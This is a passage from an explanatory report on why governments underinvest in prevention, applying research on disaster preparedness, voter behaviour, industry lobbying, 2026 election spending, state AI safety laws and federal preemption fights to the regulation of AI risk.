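| Voters want money for themselves | Payments to individuals, separately from shared benefits | Only relief paid to individuals won votes |
| Voters remember only the last year | Spending in the year before the election | Relief had about the same effect as over three years |
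| The benefit arrives under a later president | Preparedness projects that began and ended within one term | No reward |
| Voters miss small projects | Whether preparedness won votes above some level of spending | No reward |

Only the first explanation received any support, and the test of it was incomplete. Just 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward grants made directly to them, such as money to strengthen their roofs. They also had no measure of news coverage, so they could not tell whether voters had heard about the spending.

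### Do voters dislike prevention or fail to notice it?

Voters may want prevention even if they don't reward it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults. When respondents had to choose, 69% put prevention ahead of relief and 20% put relief first. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

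The respondents then judged imaginary governors running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending, and others had refused to. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of respondents who would definitely vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 points for relief.

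Survey respondents don't have to pay for the policies they support, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots. Between 1990 and 2022, American state legislatures put 11 measures solely for natural disaster prevention on general-election ballots. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on general-election ballots over a similar period. With only 11 cases, the difference means little, but voters were evidently willing to pay for prevention when asked.

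Some of these referendums followed a disaster, which makes them harder to interpret. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. Gilens and colleagues count this as support for prevention. Healy and Malhotra treat it as a reaction to Katrina, because experts' warnings about California's levees before the hurricane had not led to large-scale action. They also doubt that such reactions last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities, but by mid-2008 only 2% called flood protection their top concern. The drop looks larger than it was because the earlier question allowed two answers.

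The survey and the election results are compatible if voters want prevention but do not know who has provided it. The people in the survey read what each governor had done, whereas real voters would have to find out, and Downs explained why most don't. The survey fits less easily with Caplan's theory, because respondents could have indulged any belief they liked and most chose the one that experts recommend. But it is also comfortable to believe that prevention is better than cure, so their answers may still fit his theory.

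Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median share for preparedness was 48%, whereas the federal government had spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness since 1985. In an experiment, people became more willing to pay for prevention when they learned that it was cheap or effective. Living through a disaster made no clear difference. If this carries over to AI, people harmed by an AI system will not necessarily become supporters of prevention, although a famous accident could still affect national opinion.

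Politicians may also be poorly informed about what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) found in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* that the American public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but state legislators wrongly thought their constituents cared more about relief. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicize a new levee, so voters may not hear about it and the legislator may not learn that they would have approved.

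Publicity might break this circle. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in planning how to use them. Between 1996 and 2000, when a Democrat was president, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9% higher in the counties that took part than elsewhere. But the agency chose the communities, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

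Few later studies repeat the full comparison. Gilens and colleagues point out that several studies confirming that voters reward relief did not measure spending on prevention. Voters do not always reward relief, either. *Money Isn't Everything*, a study of Brazil, found that receiving aid did little to raise trust in politicians or change how people intended to vote. California temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found that this policy had no overall effect on support for incumbents, but modestly increased it where homeowners had previously had less trouble with their insurance. Voters may have judged the policy by whether it was enough, given what they had already been through.

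### Why sensible voters might punish prevention

Better information about spending would not help if voters distrusted the reasons for it. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a formal model in which voters are fully rational but cannot see what motivates a politician. In the model, voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any incumbent who spent more.

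A simple example, separate from their model, shows how this can make sense. Suppose that half of all politicians are honest and half want to give public money to friends who own construction companies. A town needs a new levee 30% of the time. Honest politicians build one only when the town needs it, and the others always build. Voters can see the levee but cannot tell whether the town needs it. Of the politicians who build, only 23% are honest, so voters do better by replacing them with newcomers, who have a 50% chance of being honest.

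Honest politicians who want to keep their jobs then stop building levees, including the ones their towns need. This makes anyone who does build look even more suspicious. If dishonest politicians also value their jobs enough, nobody builds, and voters have no reason to remove anyone. Relief is less vulnerable to this problem because voters can see the ruined houses and know the need is real.

Gilens and colleagues found only limited concern about corruption, with respondents rating the risk of misspent money as a middling reason to prefer relief. Suspicion of corruption may be stronger for AI, where ordinary people find it much harder to judge what is necessary. A costly testing requirement could protect the public or shield a large developer from smaller rivals that cannot afford the tests. Voters who cannot tell which it does may reasonably distrust a politician who proposes it.

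### Beyond the next election and beyond the border

A politician may leave office before a precaution has delivered most of its benefit. Suppose a safety programme takes two years to set up and then halves a 1% annual risk of disaster. If a president has four years left, the programme will operate for two of them and lower the chance of disaster in that time by about 1 percentage point. Over 20 years, it lowers the chance by nearly 8 points, from about 18% to about 10%. A president who considers only the current term therefore counts about an eighth of the 20-year benefit, but has to fund the programme now.

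Long projects also need support from politicians who did not start them. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a larger effort to protect the city from floods. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Politicians' short horizons cannot fully explain the neglect, though, because voters in Healy and Malhotra's study also failed to reward preparedness projects that a president finished within one term.

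National governments have a similar reason to discount harm abroad. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so if an AI disaster would hurt people everywhere equally, an American government that cared only about its own residents would count 4% of the harm. If it also ignored everything after its four-year term, it would count about half a per cent of the programme's benefit over 20 years. Governments of smaller countries would count even less, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

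For the largest risks, however, even this tiny share is enormous. If a disaster would kill everyone, then at the value of life used earlier, cutting its probability by 1 percentage point is worth $34 trillion to Americans alone, more than a year of US economic output. A president who believed these numbers would fund the programme even if they counted only the benefits to Americans before the next election. When a government neglects a risk this large, the more likely explanation is that its leaders don't believe the numbers or expect no credit for acting on them.

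### Tabarrok's case against relying on governments

As noted earlier, Tabarrok predicts that governments will regulate both too much and too little. He argues that they will ignore existential risks because most of the harm would fall outside any one country and after its current leaders have left office. He compares this with public debt, where governments borrow at the expense of future taxpayers, and climate change, where they subsidise fossil fuels and pass up a carbon tax.

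He also expects governments to make some dangers worse. They gain from military power, and rules for private companies would not stop them from putting AI into weapons, policing and propaganda. His main precedent is nuclear technology. Governments restricted its civilian use so heavily that the nuclear power industry stagnated, but they raced one another to build bombs. Controls on AI might likewise slow useful applications but not the most dangerous ones.

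Tabarrok doubts that good advocacy can overcome these incentives, because even successful campaigns can produce bad laws. The American environmental movement of the 1970s won the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental reviews of projects. He says the law now exempts oil and gas projects but not solar or wind farms, so it obstructs the move to cleaner energy. Many proposals for AI would similarly require a developer to get permission before building or releasing a model.

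One reader replied that governments do not reliably push safety aside. In April 2024, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, gave a senior post at the government's new AI safety institute to Paul Christiano, who is known for his research on alignment. The reader also objected that regulating companies and building weapons are separate decisions, so the prospect of military AI is no reason to leave companies unregulated. And since companies do much of the basic research for commercial reasons, rules that slowed them would also slow military progress, even if the government did not intend it.

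The appointment is weak evidence because it required little of the government. The argument about research is stronger. Governments developed nuclear weapons themselves from the start, whereas limits on commercial training would affect armed forces that depend on commercial models. Those forces could avoid this effect by paying for their own models or obtaining an exemption, and Tabarrok would presumably expect them to try both.

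His essay also overstates how far governments are bound to ignore the risk of a global catastrophe. A country's own residents would be among the victims, and the $34 trillion calculation suggests that national self-interest could justify a great deal of prevention. The nuclear precedent still supports the narrower worry that a government may knowingly accept a danger to stay ahead of a rival.

### What American voters said about AI in 2026

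In 2024, Tabarrok thought that no government would even discuss rules against misaligned AI. American politicians now talk about the subject openly. After winning re-election in November 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused technology leaders of building bunkers while they warned that their own AI "risks human extinction" (NDTV Profit, 2026). The same report cites an NBC exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said that AI will do society more harm than good.

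This apparently strong demand for safety may not decide how people vote. Shortly before the election, the newsletter HR NEWS (2026) reported that polls found widespread wariness of AI, but that voters did not yet rank it high among the issues that decide their votes. A voter may expect AI to do more harm than good and still choose a candidate because of prices, health care or party loyalty.

An issue can also matter in a close race even if few voters put it first. Suppose that 4% of voters decide on AI alone and would otherwise have split evenly between the candidates. If three-quarters of them choose the candidate who favours stricter rules, that candidate's lead grows by 2 percentage points. Only politicians in safe seats could ignore a shift of this size.

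The exit-poll question also combined very different worries. A voter afraid of losing a job, one whose electricity bill had gone up and one who feared extinction could all have given the same answer. Only the last is asking for protection against catastrophe, so the two-thirds figure does not measure support for it.

Much of the campaigning was about data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. NDTV Profit reported that forty-three cities voted to restrict them, and HR NEWS attributed the backlash more to electricity bills than to abstract fears. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas and Ohio who used unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents. Other candidates combined concerns about AI with older complaints about technology. Annie Andrews, who won a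 Senate seat in South Carolina, campaigned for more online protection for children and for phone-free schools.

Voters can oppose a data centre more easily than a dangerous model because they can see the building, its effects arrive while the officials who approved it are still in office, and they can ask a local candidate to stop the next one. Restricting data centres in one city does little against catastrophic risk if the developer can build in another, because a dangerous model trained there would still threaten the first city. It may also deprive the public of useful AI services. The same vote can therefore put too much pressure on politicians over the local effects of data centres and too little over catastrophic risk.

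Some public concern was closer to the dangers that safety researchers study. NDTV Profit reported that Americans had become more worried during 2026 amid a series of hacks that used AI and the fight over data centres. This fits the pattern after Katrina, when the disaster created public demand for protection that expert warnings had not. The new demand may fade before governments have paid for anything that takes years to build.

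It is unclear how much AI contributed to the results. Democrats did well across the country, including in races where AI was not the main issue. A Republican strategist told Miller and colleagues that anger about data centres reflected a larger failure to explain how the party's policies helped ordinary people. Two politicians who wrote state AI laws won seats in the House of Representatives, but a third, Alex Bores of New York, had already lost his primary.

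The election also tested something easier than whether voters reward prevention, because most of the winning candidates were offering promises, which voters can judge by reading a leaflet. Healy and Malhotra measured whether voters reward a government for precautions it has already paid for. Once in office, the winning candidates will gain more from rules that voters can see than from rules they can't, such as those requiring better testing inside a developer's laboratory. This incentive can lead governments to neglect less visible precautions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government spent heavily on protecting passenger jets, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that this visible precaution may have received too much attention while flood defences received too little.

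Voters' hostility to AI may still help some catastrophic-risk laws pass, because legislators can bundle them with measures on jobs, children and electricity. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now be "much more frightened" of opposing voters on AI than of spending by the industry's supporters. Jacquez has an interest in members believing this, and they will have to weigh the risk of angering voters against pressure from companies, which can keep following the details of a bill long after most voters have stopped.

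## Does industry money lead to weaker AI rules?

Companies keep following the details of a bill because each of them has a lot to lose from it. In his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson explained why such concentrated interests have an advantage over diffuse ones, and argued that this advantage can persist even when the diffuse group has more at stake in total.

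Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $200 million each and would be worth $20 to each of 100 million households. Households would gain $2 billion and developers would lose $1 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion. Suppose also that a $10 million campaign for or against the rule would shift its chance of passing by 20 percentage points. Opposing the rule would then be worth $40 million to each developer, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. Supporting it would be worth $400 million to all the households combined, but a household that gave $10 could expect less than a thousandth of a cent in return. Even if the rule were worth $50,000 per person, the value given earlier for halving a 1% risk of extinction, the expected return on that $10 would be about one cent.

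In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) uses Olson's argument to predict that companies like Google and Facebook will shape the rules meant to constrain them. But Olson also explained how large groups sometimes get organised. A group can offer services only to its members, as a union can, or a few people may care enough to pay for everyone. The second exception matters for AI because a few wealthy donors and one frontier developer, Anthropic, pay for much of the campaigning for stricter rules.

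### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this reasoning in *The Politics of Regulation*, a book he edited in 1980. He sorted policies by whether a few people or many bear the costs, and whether a few or many get the benefits. The AI policy examples in the table are not his.

| | A few gain a lot | Many gain a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay a lot** | Interest-group politics: making developers pay publishers for training data | Entrepreneurial politics: making developers test their models for dangerous abilities |
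| **Many pay a little** | Client politics: letting household electricity bills help pay for data centres | Majoritarian politics: funding safety research from taxes |

Most AI safety laws fall in the top right cell, because a few developers would pay for a small reduction in everyone's risk. Olson's argument implies that such laws should rarely pass. Wilson thought they could pass if a political entrepreneur, such as a campaigner or an ambitious legislator, roused the public, often with the help of a scandal.

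The American car safety law of 1966 is the standard example. Ralph Nader, then a little-known lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in late 1965, accusing car makers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise at a televised Senate hearing. Within six months, both houses of Congress had unanimously passed a law allowing the government to set safety standards for cars. The industry still influenced the details, and the final law had no criminal penalties for companies that deliberately broke it.

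AI safety has had possible policy entrepreneurs, including the state legislators who wrote the first safety bills, and an embarrassing incident, the break-in at Hugging Face. But legislators working on AI have to rouse the public about a disaster that has not happened. When Congress acted on car safety, cars were killing about 50,000 Americans a year, and voters knew people who had died in crashes.

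The car makers also opposed regulation more or less together, but AI developers disagree with one another, and a developer that expects to gain from a rule may pay to support it. Both sides then have organised money, as in Wilson's top left cell, although the public still stands to gain most of the benefit.

### Ways to influence a law

Industry influence can block rules, weaken them, or make them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Only the first two clearly lead to too little safety. The third can produce a strict law that costs more than it is worth.

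Laws are easiest to block in the United States, because a federal bill has to pass both houses and survive a possible veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Weakening a bill takes more attention to detail. Issue One, which campaigns against the industry's influence, accuses Meta in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) of trying to add a clause to a children's online safety bill that would have given the industry total immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. If the accusation is true, the bill could have left children with fewer protections than they had without it.

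A large AI developer might want a strict law because it would burden smaller competitors more. Suppose that complying with a rule costs every company $20 million a year. This is less than 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $30 billion and 20% for a startup that earns $100 million. If the rule drives ten such startups out of the market and the large developer gains a quarter of their sales, it earns an extra $250 million in revenue and spends $20 million on compliance.

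Economists call the alliance that can result "bootleggers and Baptists", a phrase Bruce Yandle coined in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans removed their legal competition. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to public regulation, casts safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere, but argues that their support makes it politically easier for a company to ask for protection from rivals. It also argues that developers have a strong motive to seek such protection. The lead in AI has passed among five or six companies, and prices for generative models, adjusted for quality, have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

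This shows why a developer might want protection from competition, but it doesn't show that any developer has obtained it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also questions the case for a central regulator, notes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Its greater concern is that lawyers, hospitals, universities and others threatened by AI could use a regulator to protect their own jobs. Those groups could get strict rules on useful products while doing nothing about catastrophic risk.

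The main AI safety laws also fit the bootlegger theory poorly. Most of the duties in California's Senate Bill 53 apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a federal proposal from June 2026 has the same threshold. A large developer that wanted to burden startups would oppose exempting smaller companies. The theory may fit better if the rivals are companies just above the threshold, or developers that cannot easily control how people use their models because anyone can download and modify them.

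### What experts and public comments reveal

In 2024 Kevin Wei and co-authors published interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how industry might capture American AI rules. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over the information officials receive.

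These counts are the number of experts who raised each channel, not the number of times it changed a law. Seventeen people are too few to represent everyone who works on AI policy, and the interviews took place before most of the laws discussed below were passed. The study is most useful for showing where to look for influence, including several places that never appear in spending records.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined whether companies overwhelm officials with technical material. If they do, their comments should contain more of it than other people's. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 requests for information and proposed rules from ten federal agencies, and used language models to extract the evidence each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence, while universities,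 governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources.

Companies may not need public comments if they can already talk to officials directly. The study also did not measure whether agencies followed the advice. So its result rules out only a simple version of the theory, in which industry gains control of AI policy by submitting large amounts of research to the public record.

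### What companies spend on lobbying

Eleven large technology companies and their main trade associations reported spending $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier, according to Issue One's tally of their mandatory disclosures. Six of the companies together paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress.

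Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that the chip maker Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. These figures add up to $5.79 million, but POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the total for the three at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia reports under a definition from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying law.

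All of these totals cover every subject a company lobbied on. Anthropic's lobbying included children's online safety, chip exports and data centres' electricity costs. OpenAI's included antitrust protection for competitors that share information, which could make cooperation on safety easier. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) counts only AI-related work, and reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from it in 2025, across all clients. That figure still combines requests for stricter and looser rules, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight.

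AI companies spend little on lobbying relative to their size. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $1 on lobbying for every $3,900 of revenue at its early 2026 rate. If a rule would cost a company of that size 1% of revenue, or about $325 million a year, a year of lobbying at that level would more than pay for itself if it lowered the rule's chance of passing by 3 percentage points. So either companies doubt that more lobbying would help them, or a modest amount is enough to get their views heard. The second explanation is plausible for AI because officials depend on developers for much of what they know about the technology.

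### What the 2026 elections tested

AI companies and their owners spent far more on elections than on lobbying. They gave mainly to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which supports light, uniform federal rules, has received money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stricter oversight. Its advocacy arm had raised $80 million, according to Scripps News. Anthropic gave $40 million of that, about ten times what it spent on federal lobbying from April to September.

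| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

These figures come from NDTV Profit, which counted Leading the Future's wins while two of its races were still undecided. They contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The contest between these two groups was fairly even, but the wider field was uneven. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the election, separately from both groups, and Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races.

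Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning without its help and the other eight had a 50% chance. It should expect 42 winners even if its money had no effect. If another group backed 17 candidates who each had a 40% chance without its help, it should expect about seven winners, so ten would suggest that it had helped. These probabilities are invented, but a real estimate of influence would need some estimate of how the candidates would have done without the money.

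A winning candidate may also not act as the donors hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Conversely, a group may back a candidate who is almost certain to win in order to gain access to them, which can be worth the money even if it doesn't change the result.

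The best-known contest was the Democratic primary in Manhattan that Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million on his behalf. Observers have treated his defeat as a demonstration of the industry's power, even though his side spent nearly twice as much. The attacks on him were also not about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* describes messages that criticised his past work for Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts. One primary is not enough to tell whether voters responded to those messages, his record on AI or something else.

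A campaign against one legislator can influence others who never face one. In 2024, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000. Doug Calidas, who works for a group that wants tougher AI rules, told the Los Angeles Times that politicians of both parties were scared that AI companies would copy Fairshake. If a legislator thinks that sponsoring a safety bill brings a 20% chance of an $8 million campaign against them, they may leave the bill to somebody else. Spending records would not show this influence, because no money would have been spent against that legislator.

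The Bores campaign also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million, about three times what the campaign had cost, and the group's only named Democratic donor later said he would not give again. The two legislators who wrote state AI laws and did win seats, California's Scott Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, had Public First's help. A legislator watching this would have reason to fear the industry's money, but also to think that supporting AI rules could help their career.

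### How the state laws changed

Bills are better evidence than elections, because anyone can compare the text before and after the lobbying.

Wiener's first attempt was Senate Bill 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. It would have required the developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted several. He removed a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings.

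Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended an approach based largely on transparency. Wiener's next bill, Senate Bill 53, followed that approach. Besides the transparency rules described earlier, the bill protects employees who raise concerns, but it does not require developers to hire auditors or be able to shut a model down. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

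New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change in less time. The legislature passed Bores's bill in June 2025 over opposition from technology companies and investors. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December after legislators accepted amendments that brought it close to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

| Bill | Bans the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Largest fine |
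|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeat violations |
| California SB 53 (law) | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York RAISE Act, after amendments (law) | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both states ended up with weaker rules than their legislatures had first approved, because of their governors. A governor is an obvious target for lobbying because persuading one person is easier than persuading a majority in two chambers. The remaining fines are also small for a large developer. Anthropic earned $1 million about every 16 minutes in early 2026, so it would hardly notice a fine, though it might fear the publicity more.

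But the governors may have had good reasons to weaken the bills. Policymakers knew little about which precautions worked, and requiring developers to disclose what they do can produce evidence for a stricter rule later. Technology companies also employ many people in California and New York, so a governor who had received no money from them could still worry about driving them away. Either these reasons or industry influence could have led to the same text, and as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued, a rule that suits a company does not by itself prove capture. It is clearer that the industry did not avoid regulation altogether. Several of the largest companies opposed SB 1047 outright, but California had an AI safety law a year later.

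Colorado's 2024 AI law mainly covered discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits over it from Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the new version relies on notices to the public. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version had lost "many important safety and testing requirements". The threat of losing in court may have influenced legislators more than campaign money did.

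### Delay in Europe

Under the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were to apply from August 2026. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission first refused, but proposed a delay that November. The final amendment postponed the duties until December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

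The companies got most of the delay they asked for. They also had a reasonable case, because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. A company that had to guess at them might spend a lot of money on the wrong precautions.

The same amendment banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child abuse. Legislators strengthened the rules against a harm with identifiable victims while postponing duties whose benefits are harder to see. Voters' preference for visible protection, discussed earlier, could explain this as well as lobbying can. The delayed duties also do not address catastrophic risk from frontier models, which the AI Act covers in separate rules.

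### Attempts to override the states

Since 2025, large technology companies have focused much of their lobbying on a federal law that would preempt, or override, state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) describes this lobbying of Congress as increasing. The companies found allies in the White House and among Republican leaders in the House. Anthropic, attorneys general from both parties, and privacy and child safety groups opposed overriding state laws.

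| When | Attempt | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | A ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | A similar measure attached to another unrelated bill | Failed |
| December 2025 | An executive order to sue states and withhold some broadband funds | No court ruling that overrode a state law |
| March 2026 | A White House framework for Congress | Recommendations only |
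| June 2026 | A bipartisan draft with a three-year freeze on some state laws | Its Democratic author was rewriting the later bill |
| July 2026 | A proposed trade commission statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws | Still a proposal |

The 99–1 vote to remove the measure is hard to reconcile with a simple account of industry power. Eight large technology companies had spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, and *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes, Big Tech's lobbying* (Issue One) describes the measure as heavily backed by the industry. The measure looked like client politics, in which a few companies benefit greatly while everyone else loses some protection, and Wilson expected such measures to pass quietly. But states and their attorneys general stood to lose power and were already organised. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States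 Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) credits the amendment that removed the measure to Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, so the opposition crossed party lines.

The executive order was meant to avoid a vote in Congress. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify burdensome state laws, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported in May 2026 that the department had not finished. A president can direct federal lawyers to sue a state, but only Congress or the courts can override the state's laws.

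The March framework would have let states enforce general laws against fraud and protect children. It would not have let them regulate AI development or penalise developers for other people's illegal use of their products (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). A state could have acted against a scam that used AI, but not against a developer that trained a dangerous model carelessly. House Republican leaders endorsed the framework. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, said it lacked strong accountability for AI companies (Associated Press, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026).

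The June draft offered the states' supporters more in return. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year ban on states regulating how companies build AI systems. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans, admit licensed auditors every six months and pay up to $1 million per day for each violation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would also give $300 million over three years to a federal office that evaluates AI systems. These rules were stricter in several ways than the state laws they would have replaced. But no state could go further during the three years, and the audit requirement would then expire unless Congress renewed it.

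A single national rule can therefore increase or reduce safety, depending on what it contains. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, makes a reasonable argument for one. He warns that conflicting state laws are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some states, for example, require companies to verify users' ages but also restrict the personal information they could use to do it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied on the same panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI". Butler says there is no evidence that AI companies are unable to comply with the existing laws.

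Obernolte and Trahan later introduced a version called the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters told an exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Trahan then began to rewrite the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the change.

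Republicans were meanwhile considering a third attempt to attach an override of state AI laws to other legislation, this time a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*. Both parties need 60 Senate votes to pass a bill. Democrats will have 56 seats from January, so they need at least four Republican votes, and President Trump could still veto the bill. An override that Democrats dislike has even less chance of passing. If Congress passes nothing, the state laws stay in force. The difficulty of passing federal laws usually helps companies that want no rules, but so far it has protected the state laws they want to remove.

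## Are oversight agencies too lax or too cautious?

Once a safety law is in force, much of its effect depends on the officials who apply it. They can err by allowing something harmful or by blocking something useful. Which mistake they make more often depends partly on which one gets them into trouble.

### Two errors and the blame for each

Suppose a product will do $1 billion of good if it is safe and $4 billion of harm if it is not. If q is the probability that it is unsafe, society gains on average from allowing it when (1 − q) × 1 is greater than q × 4, which is when q is below 20%. In general, for a benefit B and a harm D, q must be below B/(B + D).

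Officials feel these losses mainly as blame. Let a be the share of the harm that they feel when they allow a dangerous product, and b the share of the lost benefit that they feel when they block a safe one. Officials who want as little blame as possible will allow the product if

q < bB / (bB + aD).

| Share of the harm felt (a) | Share of the lost benefit felt (b) | Allows the product if the risk is below |
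|---|---|---|
| Any share | The same share | 20% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 50% | 71% |

The usual prediction is that agencies are too cautious, because victims are easier to see than lost benefits. The economist Milton Friedman made this argument about drug regulators in a Newsweek column in January 1973. If a new drug kills 100 people, newspapers print their names and Congress questions whoever approved it. If officials spend two extra years testing a drug that would have prevented 1,000 deaths a year, 2,000 people die, but their families blame the disease rather than the officials.

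An official who prevents harm rarely earns much praise for it. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was an exception. She refused to approve the sedative thalidomide, and President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. Americans could see the harm she had prevented because thousands of children in other countries had been born with severe deformities after their mothers took the drug.

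Lost benefits can also become visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency created quicker routes to approval over the next few years. Companies also complain when an agency blocks their products, although they count only their own lost profit, not what customers would have gained. The prediction that agencies will be too cautious is therefore strongest when the people a product would help don't know who they are.

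### The 1962 drug law

Before 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to reject a new drug as unsafe. If it didn't, the company could sell the drug. Thalidomide led Congress to change this, even though the FDA had kept it off the market under the old law. The new law removed the time limit and required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe.

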